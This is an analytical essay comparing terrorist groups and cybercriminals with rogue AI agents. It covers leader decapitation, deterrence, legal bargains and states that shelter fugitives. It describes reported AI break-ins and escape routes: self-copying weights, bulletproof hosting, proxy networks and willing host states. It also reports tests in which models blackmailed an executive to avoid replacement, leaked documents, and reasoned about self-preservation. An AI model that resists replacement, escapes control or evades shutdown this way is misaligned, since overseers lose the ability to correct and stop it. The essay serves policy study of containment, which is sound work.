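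### How terrorist groups have ended

In *How Terrorist Groups End*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Jones and Libicki (2008) traced 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. They found that 244 were still active and 136 had splintered, meaning that the group broke up but its members went on using terrorism elsewhere. In the other 268 cases, the group ended and most of its members gave up terrorism.

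| Main reason the group ended | Share of the 268 groups |
|---|---|
| It joined the political process | 43% |
| Police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 40% |
| It got what it wanted | 10% |
| Military force | 7% |

Most groups ended for several reasons, and Jones and Libicki had to pick the most important one for each, so the percentages depend on their judgement. The percentages also exclude splintered groups, which make up a third of all the groups that broke up. With those included, politics and policing each account for a little over a quarter. A "victory" could also be luck, as when some Armenian groups disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, though they had done nothing to bring that about.

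Groups with narrow demands were the most likely to reach a settlement, because governments can grant such demands. Jones and Libicki saw no prospect of a settlement with al-Qaeda, which wanted to replace several governments with a single Islamic state. They recommended police and intelligence work instead, with local armies helping where al-Qaeda had joined an insurgency.

In 83% of the 268 cases, the group ended because its members chose to stop or because the authorities caught its most important members. A group of AI copies could end in one of these ways only if its members could decide to stop or if some were more important than others.

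### Killing or capturing leaders

Researchers call the killing or capture of a group's leaders "decapitation", and they disagree about whether it works. In *When Heads Roll* (2009), the political scientist Jenna Jordan examined 298 incidents from 1945 to 2004, measuring whether the group survived for more than two years afterwards. She concluded that the tactic is ineffective and often prolongs a group's life, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*.

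Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), reached the opposite conclusion from 207 groups that were active between 1970 and 2008. He used a method from medicine that estimates how likely a patient who has survived so far is to die in the next period. For group *i* in year *t*, the risk of ending is

h*ᵢ*(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β·x*ᵢ*)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk for any group of that age, xᵢ lists the group's features, such as its size, its allies and whether it has lost a leader, and β gives the weight of each feature. Losing a leader multiplied the risk by 3.6 to 6.7, depending on whether Price assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or for good.

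These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 5% of groups end in an ordinary year, and losing a leader quadruples that rate. Then 20% end in the year after the loss. That is a large effect, but it looks like failure because 80% of the groups survive. In Price's data, only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years. He thinks a two-year deadline sets the standard too high, and compares it to rejecting chemotherapy because patients feel worse at first. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replied that if a group collapses ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused the collapse.

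Weak groups may also be bad at protecting their leaders, in which case losing a leader would be a symptom of decline. Price tested for this with leaders who died of illness or in accidents. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end, but there were few such cases and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) made a better comparison, between successful and failed attempts on leaders, though it covered insurgencies rather than terrorist groups in general. It found that campaigns were more likely to end quickly after a successful attempt. Jordan objected that a group that survived a failed attempt may have lost a leader at another time, which blurs the comparison.

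The main study since then is Jordan's 2019 book, which covers more than 1,000 incidents and 180 groups. According to *Book Review Roundtable* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021), Jordan examines which groups survive and attributes their resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. Hamas, which had all three, survived 81 attempts on its leaders, according to a review from NDU Press (2023).

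Craig Whiteside, a contributor to the roundtable, thinks the Islamic State is even better evidence for Jordan's case than her own examples. After its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, died in 2006, the group made succession routine and attached authority to the post instead of the person. When it lost another leader in 2019, it appointed a successor without revealing who he was.

Price and Jordan agree that losing a leader has less effect on older terrorist groups. Price estimated that a group was more than eight times as likely to end if it lost its leader in its first year. The effect was half as large for groups that were ten years old, and it may have disappeared by twenty. Jordan had found a similar age threshold.

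Price's explanation, which is the part relevant to AI, is that decapitation works only if the leader matters and is hard to replace. He argues that terrorist leaders are hard to replace because they avoid writing down how the group works and fear rivals. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared nobody to take over. Drug cartel leaders are easier to replace because the money attracts successors. The death of the Colombian trafficker Pablo Escobar in 1993 did not seriously damage the cocaine trade.

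Identical copies of an AI model are even easier to replace than cartel bosses. Any copy can do the planner's job just as well, and deleting one doesn't make the others less capable. Copies also don't age or tire, so waiting for the founders to grow old won't work. In the break-in at Hugging Face, a few agents handed out assignments, but most of the others ran on the same model and could presumably have done the same.

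Losing its notes could hurt such a group. An agent can work only from its weights and the text in front of it, so it has to store passwords, plans and discoveries somewhere. At OpenAI, the message board was probably harder to replace than any single agent. A group of different models could also have a real leader. If one large model planned the work of many small ones on stolen computers, the small ones might be unable to plan without it.

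### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what someone expects to come of it. Deterrence by punishment threatens a cost afterwards, such as prison. Deterrence by denial makes the attack look unlikely to succeed, for instance by putting guards at the door. Someone who weighs the odds will attack only if

pG > k + qC

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is what success is worth, *k* is the cost of trying, *q* is the chance of being punished and *C* is how bad the punishment would be. A threat of punishment raises *q* or *C*. Denial lowers *p* or raises *k*.

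The evidence that punishing terrorists deters others is mixed. *Successful for whom?* (Fisher and Becker, 2025) compares deaths from terrorism around the world before and after American forces killed bin Laden in 2011. Deaths rose in many countries, including some where they had been falling. This counts against a strong deterrent effect, but it doesn't show that the killing caused the rise, since wars also broke out in Syria and Libya that year. A summary of Yasutaka Tominaga's study, *How Killing One Militant Can Deter Others*, reports that an attack on one group's leader can restrain other groups, but without reducing violence overall.

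Security researcher Chris Rohlf doubts in *AI Replication* (2024) that the threat of arrest would do much to deter an AI agent. "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers," he writes, though he offers this as a hunch and calls the subject understudied. He is right about the file of weights, which loses nothing when police seize a server. But a running agent may have something to lose, because it can't finish its task if someone shuts it down.

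*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes tests from 2025 in which Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Five leading models, each from a different company, blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. In control runs without the threat of replacement, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

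So these models acted on what they expected to happen to them, as deterrence requires, but the threat made them behave worse. A deterrent threat has to be conditional, with at least an implied promise not to carry it out if the other side holds back. Kyle made no such promise. In some versions, colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind, so a model that behaved well would have been replaced anyway. The tests therefore show that a threat can change a model's behavior, but they don't show whether a conditional threat would restrain a model.

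In another scenario, the models faced no threat. Their assigned goal, such as promoting American industry, clashed with the company's new direction, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. All 16 models leaked documents, at rates from 4% to 100%. The threat of replacement can't explain these leaks, so removing threats would not remove every motive for harm.

Both scenarios left the models few choices. The models misbehaved less when they suspected a test, which Salib takes as a sign that they might behave worse in real use. They are also more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

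Punishment is also harder to use against AI copies that share a goal and have no concern for their own survival. If there are ten such copies, deleting one takes away nothing it cares about as long as the other nine carry on, so *C* is close to zero unless the punishment threatens the goal itself. Human terrorists sometimes accept death for a cause, but few people can do this, and a group has to find them.

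Denial depends less on an agent's psychology, because a locked door stops someone whether or not he believes it is locked. But denial also works by discouraging attempts. A burglar who sees an alarm box usually tries another house, even if the box is empty. This discouragement may fail with a software agent, because a failed attempt may use only a little computing time. When *k* and *qC* are both close to zero, even a tiny *p* makes the attempt worthwhile. The agents at OpenAI, for example, kept trying after the company had closed the routes it knew about.

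Barriers against AI agents therefore have to be as strong as they look. Rohlf argues that simple isolation does much to stop both human and AI intruders, and that designers should assume the AI will find out how the barrier works.

### Studying and infiltrating the opponent

A developer that still has a rogue agent's weights can put the agent through the same situation a hundred times, changing one thing each time, which police can't do with a terrorist. Anthropic did this with models in its email tests, running the scenario with and without the threat of replacement, with and without an assigned goal, and with a replacement that did or didn't share the old model's aims. A developer can use the same method to find out which message makes a rogue agent stop, where it tends to hide files and what it does when nothing suggests it is being watched.

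Copies of an AI share weaknesses, so a weakness found in one could be used against all of them. For example, copies are likely to react in much the same way to an argument for giving up, whereas an argument that persuades one member of a terrorist cell may only annoy the next.

The experiments have limits. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. A thief may have retrained the stolen weights, or a rogue agent may have retrained its own, so the developer might be studying a related but different model. Even with identical weights, an agent that has read a week of messages from other agents may act differently from a fresh one, so investigators need its records as well.

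The victim also has to know whose model attacked it. In July 2026, models whose weights OpenAI held broke into Hugging Face, but neither company linked the break-in to those models until a week after it had ended.

Police can also target the trust between members of a terrorist group. They plant informers partly to gather information and partly to make members suspect each other. Price recounts that the Palestinian militant Abu Nidal, convinced that his followers were plotting against him, had 170 of them murdered in one night.

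Copies have less reason to suspect one another, but they may be easier to impersonate. The agents at OpenAI coordinated by leaving text on shared servers, and anyone able to write there could have posed as one of them. A developer could run its own copy of the model as the informer, and the copy's messages would sound like those of the other agents. The agents could protect themselves with passwords or digital signatures, but they would have to keep the passwords and signing keys secret from a defender who might control the machines they run on.

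A terrorist group has to persuade people to believe in it, and a government can help it recruit by killing civilians or creating a martyr. Jordan cites the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, the chief bomb-maker of Hamas, which led to four bus bombings that killed more than fifty people. A new copy of an AI agent doesn't have to be persuaded and only needs somewhere to run. Governments therefore can't reduce the number of copies by winning public sympathy, but they also needn't worry that deleting one will inspire others to enlist. An agent that depends on human helpers is an exception, because those people can change their minds.

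### Could anyone make a bargain with an AI?

Politics ended more of the 268 groups than anything else did. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the right laws could make peace the better choice for an AI too. Their starting point is that humans and capable AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In this table the numbers are invented, with the humans' result first and the AI's second:

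| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get by both holding back. Current law contributes to this because an AI can own nothing and humans may delete or retrain it at any time. An AI with its own aims therefore loses little by attacking first, and humans who expect that have a reason to attack before it does.

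Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AIs a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one the law gives some animals, would change much. Humans would get nothing in return, so an AI would have reason to expect them to drop it in a crisis. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Humans and AIs could then make a long series of small deals that benefit both, and either side would lose the future deals if it attacked.

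A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a year of trade is worth *g* to the AI, and the chance each year that trade will continue is *δ*. An attack succeeds with probability *p*, is worth *W* if it does, and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. The AI does better by keeping the peace if

g / (1 − δ) > pW

If *g* is 1 and *δ* is 0.95, peace is worth 20. An AI with an even chance of winning would hold back unless victory were worth more than forty years of trade. If it were certain to win, that threshold would fall to twenty. In ordinary repeated dealings, fear of retaliation discourages cheating, but a side that has lost all power can't retaliate. The bargain therefore gets weaker as the AI gets stronger, unless the gains from trade grow just as fast.

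The argument also depends on the AI having lasting aims that property can serve. An agent that only wants a passing mark on its current task has no use for money. Humans must also still have something to offer once AIs do most work better. Economists have long held that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the stronger one may still prefer to take what it wants. Finally, the contract has to bind an identifiable party. If one copy of an AI signs and another breaks the terms, a court must decide whether they are the same party.

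Trust is difficult on both sides. Humans can't easily tell an AI that intends to keep a bargain from one that is buying time. The AI can't be sure the bargain will last either, because a later parliament could repeal its rights or its developer could retrain it to have different goals. Access to the weights helps humans judge the AI's intentions, but it also puts the AI at greater risk, since a developer that can inspect the weights can usually change them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Kyle claimed that the replacement system would have the same priorities, but Claude Opus 4 reasoned that this "cannot be verified" and that it had to preserve itself.

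The proposal would help most with enforcement. Courts make companies keep their contracts largely by threatening to take their assets. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so it could be penalized in a way that Rohlf says a vector of numbers cannot. But an AI could keep its money abroad, beyond a court's reach, or let a copy with no assets do the damage. Property rights would also let an AI lawfully buy more computing power, which would make it harder to defeat.

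The history of terrorism suggests that the size of a demand matters as much as the legal form of the bargain. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a modest aim, and telling them that the check they were guarding against was switched off might have removed their reason to attack, although it would also have made cheating easier. An AI seeking control of a whole country would be more like al-Qaeda, because it would have no narrow demand that anyone could grant. Governments also worry that concessions to one group encourage others. Developers face this problem more directly, because rewarding a model for misconduct during training makes that model more likely to repeat it.

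### Ten people and ten copies

Suppose ten people want to stop a dam from being built, so every week they break into the construction firm's computers and corrupt its orders and schedules. Now suppose ten copies of one AI model run the same campaign from rented servers, because a user told them to stop the dam and then lost control of them. The model's developer still has the weights.

The government announces long prison sentences. Two of the people drop out because they have young children. The sentences don't deter the copies, and a promise to delete any copy that investigators find doesn't change the others' aim. A promise to add workers to the site after every attack might affect the copies more, because it threatens what they are trying to achieve.

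Next, the firm moves its schedules to machines with no outside connection. If the separation is complete, both campaigns fail. After two months without success, some of the people turn to lawful protest. The copies keep testing the firm's other systems for as long as someone, knowingly or not, pays for their servers.

Police then arrest the organiser, the only one of the ten who understands the firm's software. The attacks stop for months, and the group may never recover. When investigators delete the AI copy that hands out tasks, another copy reads the shared notes and takes over within minutes. If the investigators delete the notes too, the remaining copies still know how to attack software but have to rediscover what they learned about this firm.

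An offer of leniency to informers works differently on ten people than on copies of a model. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of accepting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the ten accepts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and one informer may be enough to catch everyone. The chance that all ten accept is practically zero. If the copies all reacted identically, there would be a 5% chance that all of them accepted and a 95% chance that none did. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because each has read different text and a model's output is partly random. The police make their offer once, but the developer can first test thousands of different offers on private copies and send out only the one that works best.

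The government might also move the dam a few miles upstream. Some of the people accept this and the rest quarrel with them, which is how many armed movements have split. The copies were instructed to stop the dam, so they may have no reason to settle for less. But their user could cancel the instruction with a message, which nobody can do to a person's conviction. Whether the copies would obey depends on their training, and the developer can test this. If the message stops 99% of test copies and failures are independent, there is about a 10% risk that at least one of the ten carries on, and that one could restart the other nine.

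## Shelter in other countries

In the dam example, the authorities could reach everyone they were looking for, but real fugitives often live where their pursuers have no authority. Whether a rogue AI agent could do the same depends on who would host it and why.

### Three kinds of host

The authorities in a safe haven may be willing hosts, unable ones or unaware ones, and each kind calls for a different remedy.

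A willing host knows about the hunted party and protects it. More information won't change its mind, so outsiders have to use sanctions, threats or force to make the protection do the host more harm than good. An unable host wants to act but needs help because it lacks the police, the skills or the control of its own territory. Yemen's government, for example, lost several towns to al-Qaeda's local branch in 2011 and retook them the next year with American support. An unaware host doesn't know the hunted party is there, and will usually act once someone detects it.

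The wrong remedy can do harm. Sanctions further weaken a government that is unable to act against a fugitive, and warning a government that is willingly sheltering one gives the fugitive time to leave. Outsiders often have to guess which kind of government they face, because a willing host has good reason to pretend that it can't act or doesn't know the fugitive is there.

### Bin Laden's hosts

From 1996 bin Laden lived in Afghanistan as a guest of the Taliban, who controlled most of the country. American prosecutors charged him over the August 1998 bombings of two US embassies. The United States asked the Taliban to surrender him, but they refused. *Security Council resolution 1267 (1999) on the situation in Afghanistan* deplored the "safe haven" he enjoyed and demanded that the Taliban hand him over to a country that would bring him to justice.

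The Council gave the Taliban until 14 November 1999 to comply. After that, all states had to freeze the Taliban's funds and turn away their aircraft, except for flights that a UN committee approved for humanitarian reasons, such as the pilgrimage to Mecca. The sanctions would end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had complied. The threat was properly conditional, but it still failed. Only three governments recognised the Taliban, who had little money or air traffic abroad to lose.

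On 28 September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council passed resolution 1373, which obliged every state to freeze terrorists' money, make financing them a crime and deny them safe haven. The earlier resolution had concerned only one host and one fugitive. Resolution 1373 also set up a committee that receives reports from states and helps arrange assistance for those that lack the means to comply.

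The Taliban asked for evidence against bin Laden and offered to discuss sending him to a third country. The United States refused, and on 7 October it and Britain began bombing Afghanistan. By December, force had removed the Taliban government that had willingly sheltered bin Laden, but he escaped from the mountains of Tora Bora that month.

American special forces killed Osama bin Laden on 2 May 2011 in Abbottabad, a garrison town in Pakistan, about a mile from the country's military academy. He had lived there for more than five years in a house without a telephone or internet connection. The CIA found the house by tracing a courier. American officials did not tell Pakistan about the raid beforehand because they feared a leak. A Pakistani commission of inquiry later blamed incompetence but did not rule out that some officials had helped him, so people still argue over whether Pakistan sheltered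 him knowingly. Some officers may have known he was there while their ministers did not.

### Force against an "unwilling or unable" host

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but it preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments argue that this right extends to attacks by groups. On their view, a victim state may strike a group on another state's territory without permission if four things are true:

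1. The group has carried out an armed attack or is about to.
2. The victim has asked the host to deal with it, unless asking would be pointless or would warn the group.
3. The host is unwilling or unable to do so.
4. The force is no more than the victim needs to stop the attacks.

The United States used this argument in September 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria, and Canada, Turkey and Australia followed in 2015.

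Lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine is law. Supporters point out that the UN Charter does not require the attacker to be a state, and that the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence after September 2001 without naming a state as the attacker. Opponents reply that the Charter contains no "unwilling or unable" test. They also cite the International Court of Justice, which in 1986 tied self-defence to attacks that a state sends or is substantially involved in. Mexico and Brazil have objected to the doctrine at the UN. Powerful countries would decide who is "unable", and they could fire missiles into a country whose weak government might have accepted help.

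The doctrine's first condition would probably not be met in the case of an AI's host, because most break-ins are not armed attacks. Even serious break-ins seldom lead to the use of force. Stan (2026), in *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem*, reports that the European Union and Britain blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, for an attack on Poland's energy grid that could have left 500,000 people without power in winter. They responded with sanctions. Asking the host to act first would also give the agent time to copy itself elsewhere, and destroying a datacentre would then remove only the copies inside it.

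### Bogachev and GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus was a botnet that stole banking passwords. It appeared around September 2011, and the FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* cites researchers' estimates that it infected between 500,000 and a million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States. The infected machines received commands from one another instead of from a central server, so police could not stop the botnet by seizing one machine.

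In June 2014 the department announced that it had obtained court orders to redirect the infected computers' requests for instructions to substitute servers. The FBI collected the addresses of the computers that contacted those servers. An American government team passed the addresses to its counterparts abroad and to companies, which helped the owners remove the malware. Police from eleven other countries took part, including Ukraine, where some of the gang worked, but not Russia.

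On the same day, prosecutors unsealed fourteen charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old from Anapa, Russia, whom they accused of running the network. Kopytoff (2014) reported in *Hacker ring dismantled after stealing $100 million* that he was still at large. In 2015 the United States offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest. Russia's constitution bars the extradition of its citizens.

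In 2014, the police were able to take a botnet away from its alleged operator, Bogachev, without Russia's help because the infected machines belonged to unaware owners in other countries. Whether a similar operation would work against a rogue AI depends on where the weights are. If the AI ran only on hijacked computers in cooperative countries, cleaning those computers would remove the AI itself, which is a better result than in 2014. If a copy ran in a datacentre in a state willing to shelter it and used the hijacked computers as tools, the police could take away the tools but would leave the operator in place, as they did with Bogachev.

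### Hosts for hire

Criminals who want a server that nobody will take away can rent one from a "bulletproof" hosting firm. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) describes these firms as businesses that promise to ignore complaints and police requests. One of them, Virtualine, boasted on a hackers' forum about how much abuse it had ignored. The FBI seized its web domain in October 2026. In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), a senior British police official calls this kind of hosting a digital "safe haven".

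Western governments have tried to coerce these firms directly. The United States sanctioned ZServers in February 2025 and Aeza Group, of St Petersburg, in July. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* explains that Americans may not do business with Aeza and must block any of its property they hold. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* reports that Aeza had rebranded and built new infrastructure by November. A second round of sanctions covered front companies in Britain, Serbia and Uzbekistan.

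That round also hit Media Land, another St Petersburg firm, which the United States, Britain and Australia accused of serving ransomware gangs. InternetUA's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (2026) reports that the European Union added Media Land and its owner to its own sanctions list on 13 July 2026. The same month, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment from December 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* puts the victims' losses at more than $62 million.

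Some of Media Land's equipment operated outside Russia, in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, according to the US Department of Justice. A firm in a country that protects it can therefore rent its customers machines in countries where the police would cooperate if they knew.

Sanctions on such firms are a form of suppression. Alongside the November round, American agencies published a guide for internet providers and network defenders. The Record reports that the guide is meant to make bulletproof hosting less effective and push criminals towards ordinary providers, which answer complaints. Aeza's new names show how easily a firm can get around a sanctions list, and the service itself is cheap. CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions First VPN Service, others for abetting ransomware gangs* (2026) covers a company that sold anonymous connections and advertised its refusal to help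 the police. Ransomware gangs paid it between $58 and $723. European police arrested its administrator in May 2026, which probably hurt the business more than the sanctions that followed in July.

### Asking another country for help

A detective can't order a datacentre abroad to hand over its records. She normally has to rely on mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to gather evidence. Her request goes through her own justice ministry to the ministry in the other country, then to a local prosecutor, often to a judge, and finally to the company that holds the data. The answer comes back the same way. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests.

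The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty in force since 2004, speeds up part of the process of investigating computer crime across borders. Its roughly eighty members must outlaw the same basic computer crimes, keep a 24-hour contact point, and be able to preserve data for at least sixty days while another member prepares a formal request for it. The United States and Japan are members, but Russia and China are not.

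Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and more than sixty states, including Russia and China, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification. Members will have to help one another collect electronic evidence on any crime that carries at least four years in prison. Human rights groups object that in some countries these crimes include criticising the government. A member may refuse a request that it considers harmful to its sovereignty or security, so a willing host could join and still protect a hacker it finds useful.

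Both treaties cover crimes that people commit intentionally. When an AI agent breaks into a system, police can start by looking for an unknown human intruder, as the FBI presumably would have done when Hugging Face contacted it in July 2026. Once they learn that no person directed the attack, a foreign judge might reasonably ask what crime they are investigating. Neither treaty lets one country order a shutdown in another.

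### What an AI agent would need from a host

Bin Laden needed a house, food, money and a trusted courier, who led the CIA to him. An AI agent needs suitable chips, electricity and a network connection. It can cross a border without papers, and neighbours can't recognise it.

A model about the size of the full DeepSeek-R1 occupies 700 gigabytes. It can run on one server with eight high-end chips, which uses about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles. Copying the weights to another server would take about an hour and a half over a connection of one gigabit per second. An agent that always had another server ready could therefore change hosts more than 4,000 times in the ten months that an average legal request took in 2013. It would need only one such server to survive, though a large operation would need many.

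A model can be copied to a new country while remaining in the old one, whereas a person has to leave the old country and may be caught on the way. This especially undermines attempts to coerce the host government. The Security Council could promise to lift its sanctions once the Taliban gave up bin Laden because everyone would have known whether they had. A government that surrendered a model's weights could keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. Other countries could therefore never safely lift their sanctions, which would give the host less reason to comply.

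An AI agent also depends on its host more than a fugitive does. Bin Laden could have survived a power cut or left the house. An agent with a single host stops when the host turns off the server, so it keeps running only as long as the host wants it to or fails to notice it.

### Would a state take one in?

The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists a rogue state's datacentre and any other computers that "humanity wouldn't turn off" as possible refuges. It does not explain why a state would agree. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) offers a motive, although it is about agents that governments build for themselves. States already threaten one another's electricity, fuel and water by hacking, and an agent that could do this without human help would be a powerful means of coercion. It could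 also serve as a "cyber dead hand", retaliating automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar think this would appeal most to small countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. They expect states to deploy such agents before fully testing them.

A runaway agent would offer such a country a weapon it hadn't had to develop, and the agent would need only one country to agree. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members had a 2% chance of sheltering it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98¹⁹³, or about 98%. But most advanced chips are in a few countries, and if only ten states could run the agent, the chance falls to about 18%. The states' decisions also wouldn't be independent, since all would hear the same warnings.

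Those who think no state would shelter an escaped agent reply that any government would be afraid to. The agent has already escaped its developer and could escape its host too. The host would be giving it chips and a connection inside the country, where domestic banks and power stations would be among the easiest targets to reach. Other states might retaliate. A government that wants an AI for hacking could train an open-weight model instead, and would have more reason to trust it. Dubber and Lazar come close to this view. They warn governments not to give such agents to proxy groups, because an unreliable partner might let one spread beyond its purpose. But they offer this advice because they think some governments would be tempted.

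A third possibility is that a state would take the weights and confine the agent. The Taliban had to accept bin Laden as he was, because nobody could copy him or retrain him to want something else. A government that obtained a runaway model could delete the running agent, study the weights and train a more obedient version. The weights would survive beyond their developer's reach, but the agent would stay confined for only as long as the government's security held. OpenAI's agents had unauthorised internet access for weeks, even though OpenAI knew its own models better than a foreign government would.

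### How states have treated useful militants and hackers

States have faced similar choices about people, and some will evidently take enormous risks to shelter someone whose cause they share. The Taliban sheltered Osama bin Laden through two years of sanctions and lost control of Afghanistan as a result. They returned to power in August 2021, and less than a year later an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in Kabul.

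Governments that shelter someone only because he is useful to them give in to outside pressure more easily. Sudan made bin Laden leave in 1996 under American and Saudi pressure. Syria had sheltered Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of a Kurdish armed group fighting Turkey, for much of two decades, but expelled him in October 1998 after Turkey threatened war. Öcalan then went from country to country looking for another host, and Turkish agents caught him in Kenya four months later. An AI agent would not be exposed in this way, because it could already have copies running elsewhere when its host gave in.

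States that shelter militants have often come to fear them too late. Pakistan's security services backed militant groups for use in Afghanistan and Kashmir. Other militants from the same networks turned on Pakistan, and in 2014 they killed more than 130 children at an army-run school in Peshawar. Jordan let Palestinian fighters operate from its territory until they had almost formed a second government, then drove them out in a short civil war in 1970 and 1971. Jordan won because its army was still stronger than the fighters when it acted.

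Russia's treatment of hackers follows clearer rules. They seem to be safe there while they are useful, or at least do no damage at home. According to US Justice Department indictments, the Russian government gave money to two groups that attacked targets abroad. Researchers at the Dutch security firm Fox-IT reported in 2015 that someone had used GameOver Zeus to search computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for secret documents, which suggests one reason Russia might have protected Bogachev. Stan describes a European decision to treat Russian spies, criminals and supposedly independent activists as a single "ecosystem". Yet the US Treasury notes that Russian police arrested two of Aeza's owners for hosting a Russian market for illegal drugs. In January 2022 they also arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at America's request, a few weeks before the invasion of Ukraine ended most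 such cooperation.

States have repeatedly sheltered dangerous people and groups and managed the danger by setting conditions, so the claim that every state would refuse a capable AI out of fear looks too strong. But conditions work only if the host can punish a guest who breaks them. Russia can jail a hacker, while punishment would have little effect on an AI with copies in other countries. A careful government would see that sheltering such an AI meant giving up the control that made its earlier guests tolerable.

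Governments would judge that danger differently, however, and the agent would probably be taken in by whichever government thought it safest. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Even if most governments judged the risk correctly, the most careless one with enough chips to run it could still take the agent in.

### Hosts that don't know

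An agent may not need anyone's protection if it can pass for an ordinary customer. A company that rents out computing power sees a customer's name, payments and amount of use. An agent running on its servers would look much like the many legitimate businesses that run AI models there. The company has good reason to look for anyone using its chips without paying, but much less reason to investigate a false customer who pays on time, because that customer brings in income.

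Network traffic might not reveal the agent either. Dubber and Lazar list four large data thefts, including one from the telephone company AT&T in 2024, in which hundreds of gigabytes, about the size of a large model, left without anyone noticing in time. An agent could also disguise where it was connecting from. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) describes a network of at least two million compromised devices, many of them smart TVs and streaming boxes. A service owned by a publicly traded Israeli company rented out the devices' internet connections with little or no consent from their owners. A television can't run a large model, but an agent in a distant datacentre could route its traffic through one so that it appeared to come from a home.

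Action can follow quickly once an attack is detected. Three security firms published their findings about the Popa botnet on 19 June 2026, and the FBI announced on 2 July that it had seized hundreds of its domains. In the AI break-ins of that summer, Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, but two of the organisations that Claude had broken into noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

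Even after investigators find every host, nobody may have the power to stop all the copies of a rogue agent at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings in which AI agents interact. When one organisation runs every agent, it can control all of them. When several organisations share a platform, each gives up some of that control in return for common rules. On the open internet there is "no central governing authority". The report covers agents that companies deploy deliberately, but a rogue agent spread over several companies would be even harder to stop. OpenAI could halt the agents on its own machines, and Hugging Face could lock them out of its systems, but neither could give orders to the other. A court can order a shutdown only within its own country, so investigators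 would need five sets of orders for an agent spread over five countries, and the first shutdown could warn the remaining copies.

| | Terrorist group | Cybercriminals | Rogue AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing host: coerce it | The Taliban kept bin Laden despite sanctions, and only an invasion ended their protection | Russia sheltered Bogachev; Aeza rebranded after sanctions | No known case; a state that gave in could secretly keep a duplicate |
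| Unable host: assist it | Yemen retook towns from al-Qaeda with American support | American officials sent other countries the addresses of machines infected with GameOver Zeus | A government without the skills to find or stop the agent would need help within hours |
| Unaware host: detect the guest | Pakistan, if its officials really didn't know; the search took almost ten years | Owners of at least two million devices in the Popa botnet | Hugging Face, for about two and a half days; possibly a cloud firm with a false customer |

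## Copies, and whether all of them can be removed

Even if every government joined the search, investigators would still have to find each copy of a rogue AI. Terrorist groups and malware have both come back after apparently being eliminated, but for different reasons, and only some of those reasons apply to an AI.

### What is left after a crackdown

A terrorist group can recover from a small remnant. In June 2010 the American commander in Iraq said American and Iraqi forces had killed or captured 34 of the 42 top leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq in about three months. The survivors hid, broke hundreds of comrades out of prison, and found a new base in Syria when civil war began there. In June 2014 they captured Mosul, a city of more than a million people, and renamed themselves the Islamic State.

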